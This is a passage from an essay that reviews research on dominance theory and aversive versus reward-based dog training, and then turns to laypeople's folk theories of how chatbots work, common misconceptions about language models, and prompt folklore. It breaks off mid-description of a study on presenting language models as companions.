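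Kubinyi and Wallis (2019), in *Dominance in dogs as rated by owners corresponds to ethologically valid markers of dominance*, surveyed 1,151 Hungarian owners of at least two dogs, and 87 per cent said that one dog of a pair was the "boss". The boss usually got the better food and resting place, won more fights, and licked the other dog's mouth less. These answers are weaker support for the idea of rank among dogs than they seem, because the same person judged both the rank and the behaviour, and the survey recruited people through a social media group on dog behaviour. Van Kerkhove (2004), in *A fresh look at the wolf-pack theory of companion-animal dog social behavior*, also pointed out that dogs don't all want things equally, so a dog that leaves a marrowbone to its housemate may be deferring or may not want it much.

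Several groups of dogs have formed rank orders. Among pets, the order is patchy and involves little violence. This gives some support to the claim that dogs resemble wolves, but it is far from the constant struggle in the alpha model.

### A rank order without ambition

The argument between Bradshaw's group and Schilder, Vinke and van der Borg (*Dominance in domestic dogs revisited*, 2014) is only partly about whether dogs have ranks. Bradshaw and colleagues accept researchers using "dominance" to summarise who defers to whom, but object to treating it as a trait of a dog or as something the dog wants.

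A dominance hierarchy can form even if no animal in it wants a higher rank. Imagine two dogs that meet over a toy, each equally likely to back off. By chance, one does, and this makes it slightly more likely to back off from the same dog next time. After enough meetings it always gives way. An observer would correctly record that the other dog is dominant, though neither has any idea of rank. Bradshaw and colleagues point to robots that formed stable dominance hierarchies from similar simple rules. They think dogs learn from each encounter in much the same way, and that owners and trainers have mistaken the resulting behavior for a desire to dominate.

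Schilder and colleagues defend the idea of formal dominance, a lasting difference in status that dogs express through signals that go only one way, whatever the situation. Licking another dog's muzzle may be one such signal. In the Rome pack, this kind of greeting never went both ways within a pair. Schilder and colleagues asked why it would be so one-sided if it only served to keep the peace.

Bradshaw and colleagues answered that the greeting is mainly friendly. It comes from the way wolf pups lick at their parents' mouths to get food, and they thought it was named "submission" because Schenkel first described it in artificial packs of unrelated wolves. They suggested that if Mech's field studies had come before the zoo studies, zoologists might have called it affectionate. To explain why one dog gives the greeting and the other doesn't return it, they proposed that dogs follow a simple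 rule of being friendly to every group member older than themselves.

The evidence for that rule is mixed. Age correlated with rank at the daycare but not among the dogs that van der Borg and colleagues studied. Kubinyi and Wallis found that age explained the differences between two dogs no better than the owner's view of which was boss. On this point Schilder's side has the stronger argument, and some dogs probably have lasting status relationships that age alone can't explain. But a one-way signal still doesn't show that the dog giving it wants to swap ranks with the other.

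There is also little sign of a dominant type of dog. In one well-tested personality questionnaire, owners who called their dog "dominant" also tended to call it nosey, opportunistic, proud and thorough. The resulting score did not correlate with how friendly or aggressive the dog was.

### Whether a dog ranks its owner

Nearly all of these studies watched dogs with other dogs. Applying their findings to owners requires assuming that dogs rank people in the same hierarchy as other dogs.

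Schilder and colleagues argue that dominance is "likely to play a role" between dogs and people. People express status through posture and other wordless signals that resemble those of dogs, so a dog could well read them as it would read another dog's. Bradshaw and colleagues agree that dogs are extremely good at reading human body language, but say that their opponents offer no evidence that dogs read it as a sign of rank.

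Kubinyi and Wallis describe experiments by Péter Pongrácz and colleagues in which dogs that ranked above another dog in the household were more likely to copy a human demonstrator, while lower-ranking dogs learned better from other dogs. This fits poorly with the popular belief that a household's top dog is the one least willing to follow its owner. Copying isn't obedience, and a high-ranking dog might still regard the demonstrator as a superior, but the result doesn't suggest that rank among dogs makes a dog less interested in what people do. Dogs may count people in their ranking, but there is very little evidence that they do.

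### Disobedience as a bid for rank

The most important claim for a trainer is that a disobedient dog is trying to raise its rank. Schilder and colleagues come closest to defending this claim, though for aggression rather than disobedience. They argue that a dog that attacks a person when there is nothing to compete for must be trying to improve its status. They also say that a dog whose rank relative to its owner is unclear is more likely to attack when the owner's posture is low.

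Bradshaw and colleagues reply that nobody can tell from a victim's report whether the dog saw something to compete for. When they look into the history of attacks that owners say happened for no apparent reason, they generally find a trigger, such as something the dog had learned to fear. Dogs often show a mixture of fear and appeasement after an attack, which is odd behaviour for an animal that has just raised its status. If a low posture signals submission, it ought to calm a dog that wants to be in charge.

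That last reply is weaker than the others, because a challenger might well choose the moment when its rival looks weak. The evidence about fear is better, though it comes from dogs whose owners sought expert help and depends partly on what those owners remembered. Neither paper reports an experiment that tests the two explanations against each other.

Such an experiment is easy to describe, because the explanations differ on what should carry over from one situation to another. If a dog tracks rank, making it wait until its owner has eaten should also make it more obedient in the park, whereas a dog that learns from separate encounters should learn only to wait at mealtimes. *Using “dominance” to explain dog behaviour is old hat*, the University of Bristol's announcement of the 2009 paper, confidently took the second view. But the study was of dogs interacting with other dogs, and its claims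 about dogs and people rested mainly on clinical experience.

The case for dominance is even weaker for everyday disobedience. Kubinyi and Wallis note that people call a dog dominant when it jumps up at its owner. They say the idea that such a dog is trying to control its owner comes from mistaken models of the wolf pack. Schilder's arguments about attacks give no reason to think that a dog pulls on the leash or digs up a flower bed because of rank.

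Two readers who commented on McConnell's review described how the theory had badly misled them. One was looking after a neighbour's dog when it kept grabbing her arm and pulling, until she lost patience and threw it on its back, as she remembered the monks recommending. Later that day she worked out that the dog had been trying to bring her to its owner, who was having a breakdown. The other reader tried alpha rolls on a dog that kept escaping. They didn't work, and she quickly realised that she was punishing the dog for coming home. These are only anecdotes, but the second shows where the alpha theory and learning from consequences lead to different predictions. Under the alpha theory, putting the dog in its place should make it stay, but if dogs learn from consequences, it will learn that coming back is unpleasant.

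### Forcing a dog to submit

The two sides agree on the last claim. Schilder and colleagues think dominance probably matters between dogs and people, but they advise owners not to enforce it because of the risks. Bradshaw and colleagues add that enforcing it harms the dog. So even a trainer who accepts all of Schilder's argument can't use it to justify the alpha roll.

The alpha roll can still seem to confirm the theory whatever the dog does. An owner who believes the theory sees a limp dog as submitting and a biting dog as still fighting for the top place and needing firmer handling. The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior's *Dominance Position Statement* warns that animals under threat may respond with aggression without trying to be dominant. A dog may freeze or bite when pinned because it is frightened, so neither response shows that it wanted to be in charge.

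Rachel Casey, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, said that their referral clinic very often saw dogs that had learned to be aggressive to avoid punishment they expected. The owners were often horrified to hear that the dog was terrified of them. These cases show that force can produce the behaviour it is supposed to cure, but not how often it does, because owners would have no reason to bring in a dog that went quiet after one pinning.

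## What dog trainers and owners believe now, and why the methods outlasted the theory

Most professional dog trainers no longer describe their work in terms of rank, but many still use methods that trainers once justified by it. Cavalli and Fenwick (2025), in *A Survey of the Professional Characteristics and Views of Dog Trainers*, asked 706 Canadian trainers which terms they were likely to use for their methods. About 10 per cent were likely to use "pack leader", 2 per cent "dominance theory" and 89 per cent "positive reinforcement". Thirty-nine per cent were likely to use "balanced", which usually means combining rewards with aversive methods, those that rely on something the dog dislikes.

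Trainers were much more likely to use aversive tools than to talk about pack leaders. Of the 706 trainers, 214 were likely to use or recommend a prong collar, which presses on the neck when the dog pulls, and 185 an electronic collar, which gives shocks. Only 74 were likely to use the term "pack leader". So at least 140 of the 214 trainers who were likely to use or recommend prong collars, about two-thirds, were not likely to use the term.

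These figures measure the words trainers use, and a trainer might believe in rank but avoid an unfashionable term. The sample also probably leans towards gentler trainers. Cavalli and Fenwick recruited by email and through paid advertisements on social media, and their team had ties to an animal welfare charity that accredits reward-based trainers, which they think may have put some trainers off taking part. If so, talk of pack leaders and the use of prong collars are both more common in Canada than the survey suggests.

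DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, chose their sample more carefully, but it was much smaller. They drew names at random from three American professional directories with about 4,500 members, invited 160 trainers and interviewed 35. Of these, 18 used aversive methods and 17 did not. Only people who had used an aversive method at some point could take part, so the study includes few lifelong reward trainers. It also leaves out everyone outside the directories, among whom old ideas may be more common.

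Both groups rejected the alpha roll, which the Monks of New Skete had popularised. A trainer who used other aversive methods said, "Forcing a dog into submission, I don't believe in that." One of the 35 still followed a pack-leadership model and said that seeing other approaches had strengthened this belief. DeLeeuw and Williams report no exceptions to the rejection of alpha rolls, so this trainer seems to have kept the theory but dropped its best-known technique.

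The other trainers who used aversive methods mostly defended them without mentioning rank. They cited preventing bites, getting faster results, communicating clearly with the dog, and letting it run off the leash safely. None of these reasons depends on how wolves live. Konrad Most and William Koehler used force before the alpha model reached dog training, and trainers today can still use it without believing the model.

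### What owners mean by "in charge"

Owners still accept some of the theory's language. In *Beliefs About Cats and Dogs Among Pet Owners and Former Owners*, Howell, Diverio and Menor-Campos (2025) asked 224 people how far they agreed with statements such as "dogs need to know who's in charge". For that statement, 42 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. Among the false or doubtful statements about dogs, only "a dog must never bite their owner" had higher average agreement.

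It isn't clear that the 42 per cent believe in the alpha model. As Howell and colleagues point out, some may only have meant that dogs need boundaries. Kubinyi and Wallis found a similar problem with the word "dominance", which owners may use simply to mean having power over others. Fewer people agreed with the specific rules taught by pack-leadership teachers. About 27 per cent thought a person should go through a door before the dog, and 13 per cent thought dogs should eat after people. Only 6 per cent accepted mild physical punishment as a training method.

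The researchers advertised the survey on their own social media pages and asked followers to share it. More than 90 per cent of those who answered were women, 69 per cent had a degree, and over 60 per cent worked or had worked with animals. Owners in general have probably heard less about the science of dog behaviour than this group. In an earlier Spanish survey by some of the same researchers, most people agreed that dogs need to know who is in charge.

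### Reinforcement and punishment

Psychologists can explain why the old methods often worked without assuming that dogs care about rank. Their explanation goes back to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal repeats it. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent, and punishment is one that makes it less frequent. "Positive" means that something is added and "negative" that something is taken away, so neither word says whether the dog enjoys it. Popular Science's *What trainers get wrong about teaching dogs*, a reprint of a 2022 article from the magazine Undark, gives examples of all four combinations:

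| | The behaviour becomes more frequent | The behaviour becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Something is added | Positive reinforcement: the dog gets a treat for sitting | Positive punishment: the owner tugs the leash |
| Something is taken away | Negative reinforcement: a shock stops when the dog obeys | Negative punishment: the owner turns away from a dog that jumps up for attention |

Aversive methods use positive punishment and negative reinforcement. Suppose an owner jerks the leash whenever the dog pulls, and after a week it pulls less. The owner may think the dog has accepted a leader, but the dog could equally have learned that pulling hurts.

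If punishment is whatever makes a behaviour rarer, then punishment works by definition, so the definitions don't explain anything by themselves. The explanation is a further claim, that a dog changes the particular behaviour that had the consequence, in situations like the one where it happened. This claim could be wrong. It predicts, for example, that if only its owner ever jerks the leash, a dog may go on pulling when a neighbour walks it.

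Owners, like dogs, learn from consequences. If shouting at a barking dog makes it stop for a minute, the owner becomes more likely to shout next time. The end of the noise negatively reinforces the shouting, even if the dog barks just as much the next day.

### Punishing after a bad day

Punishment can also seem to work when it has no effect at all. Suppose a dog has two, four or six incidents of barking at strangers each day, all with equal chance, whatever happened the day before. The owner puts up with two or four but punishes the dog after a day with six. The next day will again bring two, four or six incidents, so on average it brings

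(2 + 4 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4

That is two fewer than on the day of the punishment. The owner sees an improvement two times out of three, and the dog never gets worse, because six is the most it ever does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After an extreme result, the next one tends to be closer to the average, because extreme results are unusual.

Now suppose the owner also gives the dog a treat after every day with only two incidents. The next day averages four, so the dog seems to behave worse after a treat. An owner who kept a careful diary for a year would find that the dog behaved better after punishment and worse after treats, even though neither had any effect.

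If punishment did help, and cut the next day's average to three, the owner would see a drop of three incidents, but a drop of two would have happened anyway. To measure the effect of punishment, the owner could toss a coin after every six-incident day, punish the dog only on heads, and compare the days that followed heads with those that followed tails, but hardly any owner would do this.

Professional trainers face the same problem, because owners tend to ask for help when things are bad. Some trainers in DeLeeuw and Williams's study complained that clients call only after something has gone wrong. If clients call in an unusually bad week, the weeks after the trainer's visit will be better on average, whatever the trainer does.

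Most trainers who use aversive methods also use rewards, which makes it still harder to tell what worked. In the Canadian survey, 96 per cent were likely to use food treats. When a dog trained with both a prong collar and treats improves, the trainer can credit the collar, the treats, or the dog's acceptance of a leader.

### What aversive methods do to dogs

Herron, Shofer and Reisner (2009) surveyed owners who had taken their dogs to a veterinary behaviour clinic. Several confrontational methods, including hitting, staring the dog down and the alpha roll, each drew an aggressive response from at least a quarter of the dogs they were tried on. This is much better evidence of danger than the monks' reports of bitten owners. But dogs at such a clinic already have behaviour problems, often aggression, so the rate among ordinary pets could be much lower. For each method, most of the dogs did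 not respond aggressively, so many owners would have had no reason to stop.

Surveys of owners have also linked rewards with better results. Blackwell and colleagues (2012), in *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs*, found that owners more often reported success when they had used rewards to stop a dog from chasing or to teach it to come when called. The researchers cautioned that owners who choose rewards may be better trainers, may define success differently, or may have had easier dogs in the first place.

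Other researchers have looked for effects on the dog's mood. Casey and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*, compared pairs of dogs matched by breed, sex, neuter status and age. They measured pessimism by how long a dog took to approach a bowl that might contain food. Matching rules out some explanations, but not the possibility that gloomier or more difficult dogs lead their owners to try harsher methods.

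Ruling that out requires assigning each dog a training method. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) compared methods on 63 dogs that had problems such as not coming when called. Each dog had up to 150 minutes of training over five days. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers trained 21 dogs with shock collars and another 21 without them, and reward-based trainers trained the remaining 21. The last group obeyed "come" and "sit" faster and needed fewer commands.

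According to Popular Science, more than 90 per cent of owners reported an improvement, whether their dogs had worked with the shock-collar trainers or the reward trainers. An owner's satisfaction was therefore almost no evidence that one method worked better than the other.

Rebecca Sargisson and Ian McLean published a critique of this study. The reward trainers had worked at a different time and place from the others, so the difference in results might come from the trainers or the setting. Nobody had measured how obedient the dogs were beforehand. Most of the recall tests used a long leash, so they don't show what the dogs would do without one. These are serious objections to the finding that rewards worked better, but they do less to weaken the more modest conclusion that dogs like these can learn to come without shocks.

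### The lure trial

The best-known result in favour of shock collars comes from *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024). DeLeeuw and Williams describe it as the only published randomised trial to compare shock collars with food rewards. Anamarie Johnson, who had deplored the revival of the alpha idea, and Clive Wynne tested whether dogs could learn to stop chasing a piece of plastic that a machine pulled quickly across a field. Of 30 dogs, 19 chased it keenly enough to continue, and the researchers randomly assigned those 19 to three groups.

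The same two trainers worked with every dog and used the word "banana" as the signal to stop, because none of the dogs was likely to know it from earlier training. In the shock group, when the dog reached the lure, the trainer said "banana" and shocked the dog, then repeated both until it moved away. Dogs in the two food groups first spent 20 minutes hearing "banana" just before a treat fell into a metal bowl. When they later ran at the lure, the trainer said the word and dropped a treat into a bowl at the starting point, 23 metres behind them. One food group faced the lure at full speed from the beginning, and the other started with it standing still.

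Eight dogs began in the shock group, but the researchers removed two that had received more than the permitted 20 shocks. The other six stopped chasing within two sessions. On the final day they passed all three tests in the same field, and four of the six also did not chase a new lure in a new field. The abstract reports that 67 per cent chased in this last test, but the detailed results show that 67 per cent passed. None of the 11 dogs in the food groups passed any test.

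DeLeeuw and Williams list the small sample among the trial's weaknesses, but chance is a poor explanation for such a clear difference. Suppose the method made no difference and six of the 19 dogs, not including the two that were removed, were going to stop chasing anyway. The probability that random assignment would put all six in the shock group of eight is 28 in 27,132, or about 1 in 970.

A better objection is that the food training was poor. Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024) pointed out in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?* that these dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. The ethologist Karolina Westlund goes through the procedure step by step in *A critique of the "banana" shock collar study*, a post on the website Illis. The trainers never practised calling the dogs back without the lure nearby. They dropped the treat before the dog had turned round,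 and a dog that ignored them could keep chasing, which it enjoyed. Westlund opposes coercive training and admits she has never owned a dog, but anyone can check these points against the published method.

Johnson and Wynne conceded some of this in their paper. They wrote that the food groups might have learned more with slower training over several days, and that they had not tested whether the treats were valuable enough to compete with a chase. Three of the six dogs that started with a motionless lure did come back when they heard "banana", until the lure began to move. The researchers kept the training short to give all the methods the same time, and speed is one of the advantages people claim for shock collars.

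The trial shows that skilled trainers can use shocks to stop some dogs chasing within a day or two. The reward programme it tested didn't do this, but that programme was short and rather clumsy, so the result doesn't rule out rewards.

The study also provides little evidence about harm. Every shocked dog yelped, but Johnson and Wynne found no difference between the groups in cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. However, only nine of the 19 dogs gave a sample every day, and the analysis left out two of those. The dogs also moved too fast for the researchers to record subtler signs of stress, such as lip licking.

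The third test bears on the alpha model, though nobody designed it to. The trainer and owner walked away and left the dog in the field with the moving lure. If the shocks had worked by making the dog submit to a leader, it might well have started chasing once the leader had gone. All six dogs left the lure alone, which fits better with the idea that they had learned to expect pain from it. Two of them failed in a new field with a new lure, and that also fits this idea better. However, the dogs still wore their collars, and a defender of the alpha model could reply that a dog respects its leader's wishes even when the leader is gone.

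### The trainers' objections to the research

Many trainers who use aversive methods know of research against those methods but don't accept it. In interviews with DeLeeuw and Williams, these trainers complained that studies relied on surveys, took place in artificial settings, or treated any sign of stress as harm. Ralf Weber, a Californian trainer who uses both shock collars and play, told Undark that supporters of reward training were picking the findings that suited them.

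The complaint about surveys is largely right. A 2017 review of the research found that punishment carries risks for dogs' welfare, but also that many studies relied on owners to report both their methods and their dogs' behaviour. DeLeeuw and Williams agree that this weakens claims about cause. But weak evidence of harm doesn't show that a method is safe, and the trainers' own evidence has similar gaps.

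One trainer cited a programme in New Zealand that teaches hunting dogs to avoid kiwi, an endangered flightless bird. The trainer said that yearly shocks had stopped 1,156 dogs from chasing kiwi, and that none chased by the fifth year. According to Johnson and Wynne's summary of the published records, 89 per cent of the dogs needed only one shock in their first session, but their aversion was weaker three years later. The dogs had also been trained with frozen or stuffed birds. Jonathan Cooper and his colleagues, in their *Response* to critics of their own collar research, noted that the kiwi studies did not show whether dogs would avoid a live bird, and did not compare shocks with any other method.

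DeLeeuw and Williams noticed that trainers who criticised comparisons of shocks and rewards often relied on studies with no reward group. A trainer who dismisses the comparisons as artificial should also doubt studies that tested shock training with a stuffed kiwi.

Weber's example has a similar problem. He described a study in which a spoken signal that the dog had failed was associated with more cortisol than a shock. It resembles a study of 42 police dogs that Johnson and Wynne discuss, in which only four dogs learned the signal well enough to be tested on it. Johnson and Wynne report that cortisol did not differ significantly between the methods.

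The argument about stress is partly about values. Some trainers said that a little discomfort can help a dog learn to cope, as exercise does for people. Researchers can measure how often a dog yelps, but measurements alone can't determine how many yelps are acceptable in exchange for letting the dog off the leash. Researchers can use them to show that a trainer has underestimated the harm. Kat Camplin, another Californian trainer, had worked with dogs that received shocks for sniffing rattlesnakes and then became terrified of garden hoses.

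### What changed trainers' minds

Of the 17 trainers in DeLeeuw and Williams's study who did not use aversive methods, 14 had given them up. About two-thirds of those who changed said that seeing dogs become frightened, distressed or reactive had made them reconsider. Many had also met a reward-based trainer or been to a workshop. One felt uneasy working with a highly rated but very punitive trainer, and then met somebody who used no force. "I honestly didn't know that that was possible," this trainer said.

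These two experiences gave trainers different kinds of evidence. A trainer who saw a dog become frightened could tell that the method did harm, but might still believe that nothing else worked. Watching someone else succeed without force showed trainers that there was an alternative. Their own practice had not given them that comparison, just as the homeowner who turned the thermostat up to 85 never saw how fast the house would warm with the dial at 70.

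An example from another species can also persuade an owner to change methods. Valli Fraser-Celin, a Canadian who had studied African wild dogs, put a shock collar on her puppy on the advice of a YouTube trainer and felt "yucky" about it. She changed her approach after hearing about someone who had used only rewards to teach a grizzly bear to cooperate with medical treatment. She reasoned that if rewards worked on a bear, she didn't need to shock a dog.

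Trainers changed in different ways with experience. Of the 18 who still used aversive methods, eight had moved from corrections towards more use of rewards, while five had started with rewards and added aversive methods later. One of those five had begun to recommend prong collars to owners who weren't strong enough to hold their dogs and might otherwise have had to give them up. The other five had mostly refined their technique. All these accounts rely on memory, and people may remember a change of mind as more reasoned or more sudden than it was.

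Trainers who changed their methods said they did so because of what they saw happen to dogs, and none cited new research on wolves. This helps explain why refuting the alpha model had little effect on the use of shock collars, since a trainer who uses a collar because it stops a dog from chasing cars has no reason to give it up after reading Mech.

Another obstacle may be that accepting the newer science would force some owners to admit they had harmed a pet they loved. Howell and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Todd (2018), in *Barriers to the adoption of humane dog training methods*, stresses simpler causes, including many owners' ignorance of the risks and the poor quality of much of the information they find.

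### Mentors, certificates and ethics

Trainers learn from people they respect, and in DeLeeuw and Williams's study, those people differed with the trainers' methods. Trainers who used only rewards often named authors with a background in the science of animal learning, such as Karen Pryor and Patricia McConnell. Those who also used aversive methods more often named other working trainers, and a few named Cesar Millan. A mentor can teach a technique that works along with a wrong explanation of why it works, and the student's results will seem to support both.

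Certification was even more closely linked to training method. All 17 reward-only trainers held a certificate from an independent body, compared with seven of the 18 others. Studying for a certificate may change how people train, but trainers may equally choose a course that suits what they already believe. The researchers' sampling may also have strengthened the link, because one of the three directories they used lists only certified trainers and promotes using the least aversive method possible, while another endorses no particular method and makes certification optional.

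The University of Copenhagen's *Dog training choices reflect owners' ethical views on animals* (2026) describes a survey in which owners with a human-centred view of animals used punishment more than owners who thought animals had rights or were entitled to good welfare. According to Faunalytics' *Ethical Beliefs Shape How People Train Their Dogs*, the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook groups, and 61 per cent of the participants worked with dogs professionally. Some groups had also discussed the survey as an attack on punishment, which may have discouraged people who defend punishment from taking part. Ethical views plausibly influence which methods people choose, but people may also adjust their ethics to fit the methods they already use.

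If ethics does guide the choice, better evidence on effectiveness will persuade some people but not others. Many of the reward-only trainers that DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed thought it wrong to use fear or pain deliberately, so a trial showing that shocks work would not have persuaded them to use shocks. Trainers who used aversive methods tended to weigh costs against benefits. One said "sign me up" if someone could match the reliability of a prong or shock collar without using one. A good demonstration could persuade that trainer, but no study has yet provided one for dogs in full chase.

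Nobody in Canada or the United States needs a licence to train dogs, so a trainer can teach the alpha model for decades without breaking any professional rule. Owners have to judge trainers themselves, mostly by results, and almost any method can seem to produce good ones. In the Canadian survey, trainers who opposed regulation were more likely to use the term "pack leader" and to use prong collars. Trainers who used the term were also less likely to suggest that a client see a vet, who might have found that the dog was frightened or in pain.

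Most trainers would accept some regulation. In Canada 62 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it. Almost all the trainers DeLeeuw and Williams studied wanted it in some form, though they disagreed about banning particular tools. Licensing may achieve less than its supporters hope. Kathrine Christ, who heads an association of animal behaviour consultants, cited a Brookings Institution paper that found licensing in other occupations did little to improve quality or safety. An exam on how dogs learn could make it harder to earn a living by teaching pack leadership, but it would probably do less to reduce the use of prong collars, because most trainers who use them no longer justify them by appealing to rank.

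## What chatbot users think is happening inside

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. The participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it produces answers, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots.

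Someone who hears "machine learning" might reasonably conclude that the chatbot learns from every conversation, although its weights stay fixed. Users who compare it to a search engine might wrongly assume that it only fetches answers that already exist somewhere.

A survey described in Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives some idea of how common different theories of AI are, which focus groups can't show. Asked what AI does when it responds to a prompt, 45 per cent of respondents said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21 per cent said it follows a script. Only 28 per cent chose the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

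The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is wrong about the language model, but less wrong about some products. Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so a user who has seen one list its sources has some reason to think of it as a search engine. The error matters most when the chatbot hasn't searched, because a user who thinks the answer was looked up has no reason to expect an invented one.

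Other users make the opposite mistake and credit the model with motives. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react to nonsensical replies. People with a computer science background or a lot of experience with language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted on its own, which they found uncanny and which made them more afraid of AI in general. Both groups saw the same kind of reply, so the difference came from the theories they already had.

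In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios, with one manipulative reply in each pair. Participants readily noticed intrusive questions and obvious bias, but they often mistook flattery for ordinary helpfulness. Some blamed the company for the manipulation, some the user, and some the model. Those who blamed the model didn't necessarily think it had motives, since people also blame a faulty brake for a crash.

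### Six misconceptions and their corrections

Lin sorts common beliefs about language models into six misconceptions, each with some truth in it.

| Belief | What is right about it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete, or a parrot | Its first stage of training teaches it to predict the next token | Later training, and the tools a product connects to the model |
| Its output is the average of the internet | Its default answers are often bland | It learns many possible continuations, including rare ones |
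| It copies its training text | It can reproduce famous or standard passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Its weights don't change during a chat, but a product may store notes | Weights, the current prompt and stored notes are separate kinds of memory |
| Safety training is a filter that can come off | Some products do add separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
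| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well and has no human body or life | Doing a task well is different from having beliefs, wishes or experiences |

Some of these corrections are stronger than others. Lin challenges the autocomplete view by citing GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored 0.44 at best. But someone who holds that view could reply that autocomplete simply works better with a database attached. The later stage of training is a better counterargument, because it can favour answers that few people would have written. The model still produces one token at a time, but this doesn't show how well it can plan, just as making one move at a time doesn't show how well a chess player plans.

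The idea of an average is easier to test with an example. Suppose people complete the sentence "My favourite colour is" with blue 50 per cent of the time, green 30 per cent and red 20 per cent. A model that has learned these probabilities and draws from them at random will name each colour as often as people do, and none of its answers is an average colour. But products often use a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If T is 0.5, the three probabilities are squared:

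0.5² = 0.25, 0.3² = 0.09, 0.2² = 0.04

Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, raises blue to 66 per cent and lowers red to 11. At a temperature close to zero, the model outputs blue almost every time. Its output is then more uniform than its training text because the product's maker chose a low temperature.

Lin is therefore right that bland output isn't mathematically inevitable. But training on people's preferences can also make "blue" more probable in the model itself, and then raising the temperature may not restore all the variety. Lin also cites a study in which stories written with a model's help were judged individually more creative but were more alike. People who type a short request into an ordinary chatbot and expect something generic will often be right.

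A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If it learned from 500 billion tokens of about four characters each, its training text took up roughly 2,000 gigabytes. That is over 140 times the size of the model, so the model can't contain a word-for-word copy of all the text, even with ordinary compression. It could still hold a small part of it, most likely the passages that appeared many times.

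Lin finds signs of this misconception in publishers' rules on AI, such as SAGE's warning that models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks". This is weak evidence of a folk theory, because the warning is true and doesn't mean that everything a model writes is copied.

The belief that chatbots learn from their users is wrong about the current conversation. It is more accurate over a longer period, because companies may use records of conversations to train later models. A user who expects the chatbot to have learned something by tomorrow is probably wrong, but the conversation could still affect next year's model.

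The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 complicates the correction about filters. In the official app, separate filters interrupt answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but the model also refuses without them. Because DeepSeek published the weights, outside groups could train the model further to answer these questions, and it kept most of its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial part of what the model had learned, but could be partly edited. So people who think of safety training as a filter are wrong to place it outside the model, but partly right that someone with access to the weights can remove its effects. They are also wrong to expect a neutral model underneath, since the training text has its own biases.

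The sixth correction has the least support. Lin writes that language models have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or consciousness, citing only an earlier paper of his or her own. Lin grants in the conclusion that the framework doesn't settle whether models genuinely understand, reason or have agency. It is good advice to describe what a model can do without assuming a mind behind it. But the claim that there is no such mind is a philosophical position, with much less support than the fact that the weights stay fixed during a chat.

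### Prompts as folklore

People also bring habits from dealing with one another. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, studied people with no AI expertise as they tried to design prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried ideas as they came up instead of testing them systematically, expected the model to take instructions as a person would, and drew general conclusions from single tries.

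This was in the days of GPT-3, an early model. Researchers already knew that it helped to put examples of the desired conversation in the prompt, according to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, but this may not occur to someone who is used to explaining things to people. Today's models follow plain instructions much better, so writing to them as one would to a colleague often works well. It is still a mistake to rely on a single try, because answers vary at random.

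Prompts that seem to work can spread widely. *Don't worry about formalities* (Gunderson, 2025) traces one called the "eigenprompt", after @eigenrobot, the user who posted it on X. It told ChatGPT to write informally and to push back instead of being polite. The October 2024 version received 7,700 bookmarks, and other users adapted it to their own tastes and tried it on other models. In February 2025, someone posted an answer from Claude, a model made by Anthropic, on how to dance to electronic music, and several people recognised the prompt from the answer's style alone.

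Gunderson calls such prompts algorithmic folklore and finds folk theories in their wording. The eigenprompt told the model to print "!!!!" if a policy prevented a straightforward answer, which assumes that a hidden policy blocks some answers and that the model can report it. It also told the model to be dismissive of irritating requests, which assumes that a request can irritate it.

It's harder to say whether the people who copied the prompt believed any of this, since they may have told the chatbot to sound irritated only to get a certain tone. The prompt clearly did change the tone, because strangers could recognise it. Users could see that it worked and pass it on, along with its assumptions about policies and feelings, but the change of tone wasn't a test of those assumptions.

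An experiment by Popowski and colleagues may explain why people borrow theories from one another and keep those that conflict with what they see. Participants favoured explanations that were familiar and formed a single idea, and when no such explanation was also accurate, they had to trade one quality for another. "It's a search engine" and "it's like a person" are both familiar, single ideas, while an account that separates weights, prompts and stored notes is neither familiar nor a single idea. The experiment was about social media feeds, so it only suggests how people might think about chatbots.

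### Companions, tools and machines

People easily imagine a mind behind a chatbot because they type to it in the same kind of window they use to message friends. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* says that a few natural-sounding replies in such a window can increase an AI's impact on people. The way others talk about chatbots also affects what users believe about them.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with three videos, each under five minutes long. All three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. One then explained how a model generates text, another described the tasks a model is suitable for, and the third presented a model as a possible companion with intentions. In November 2024, the researchers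 randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

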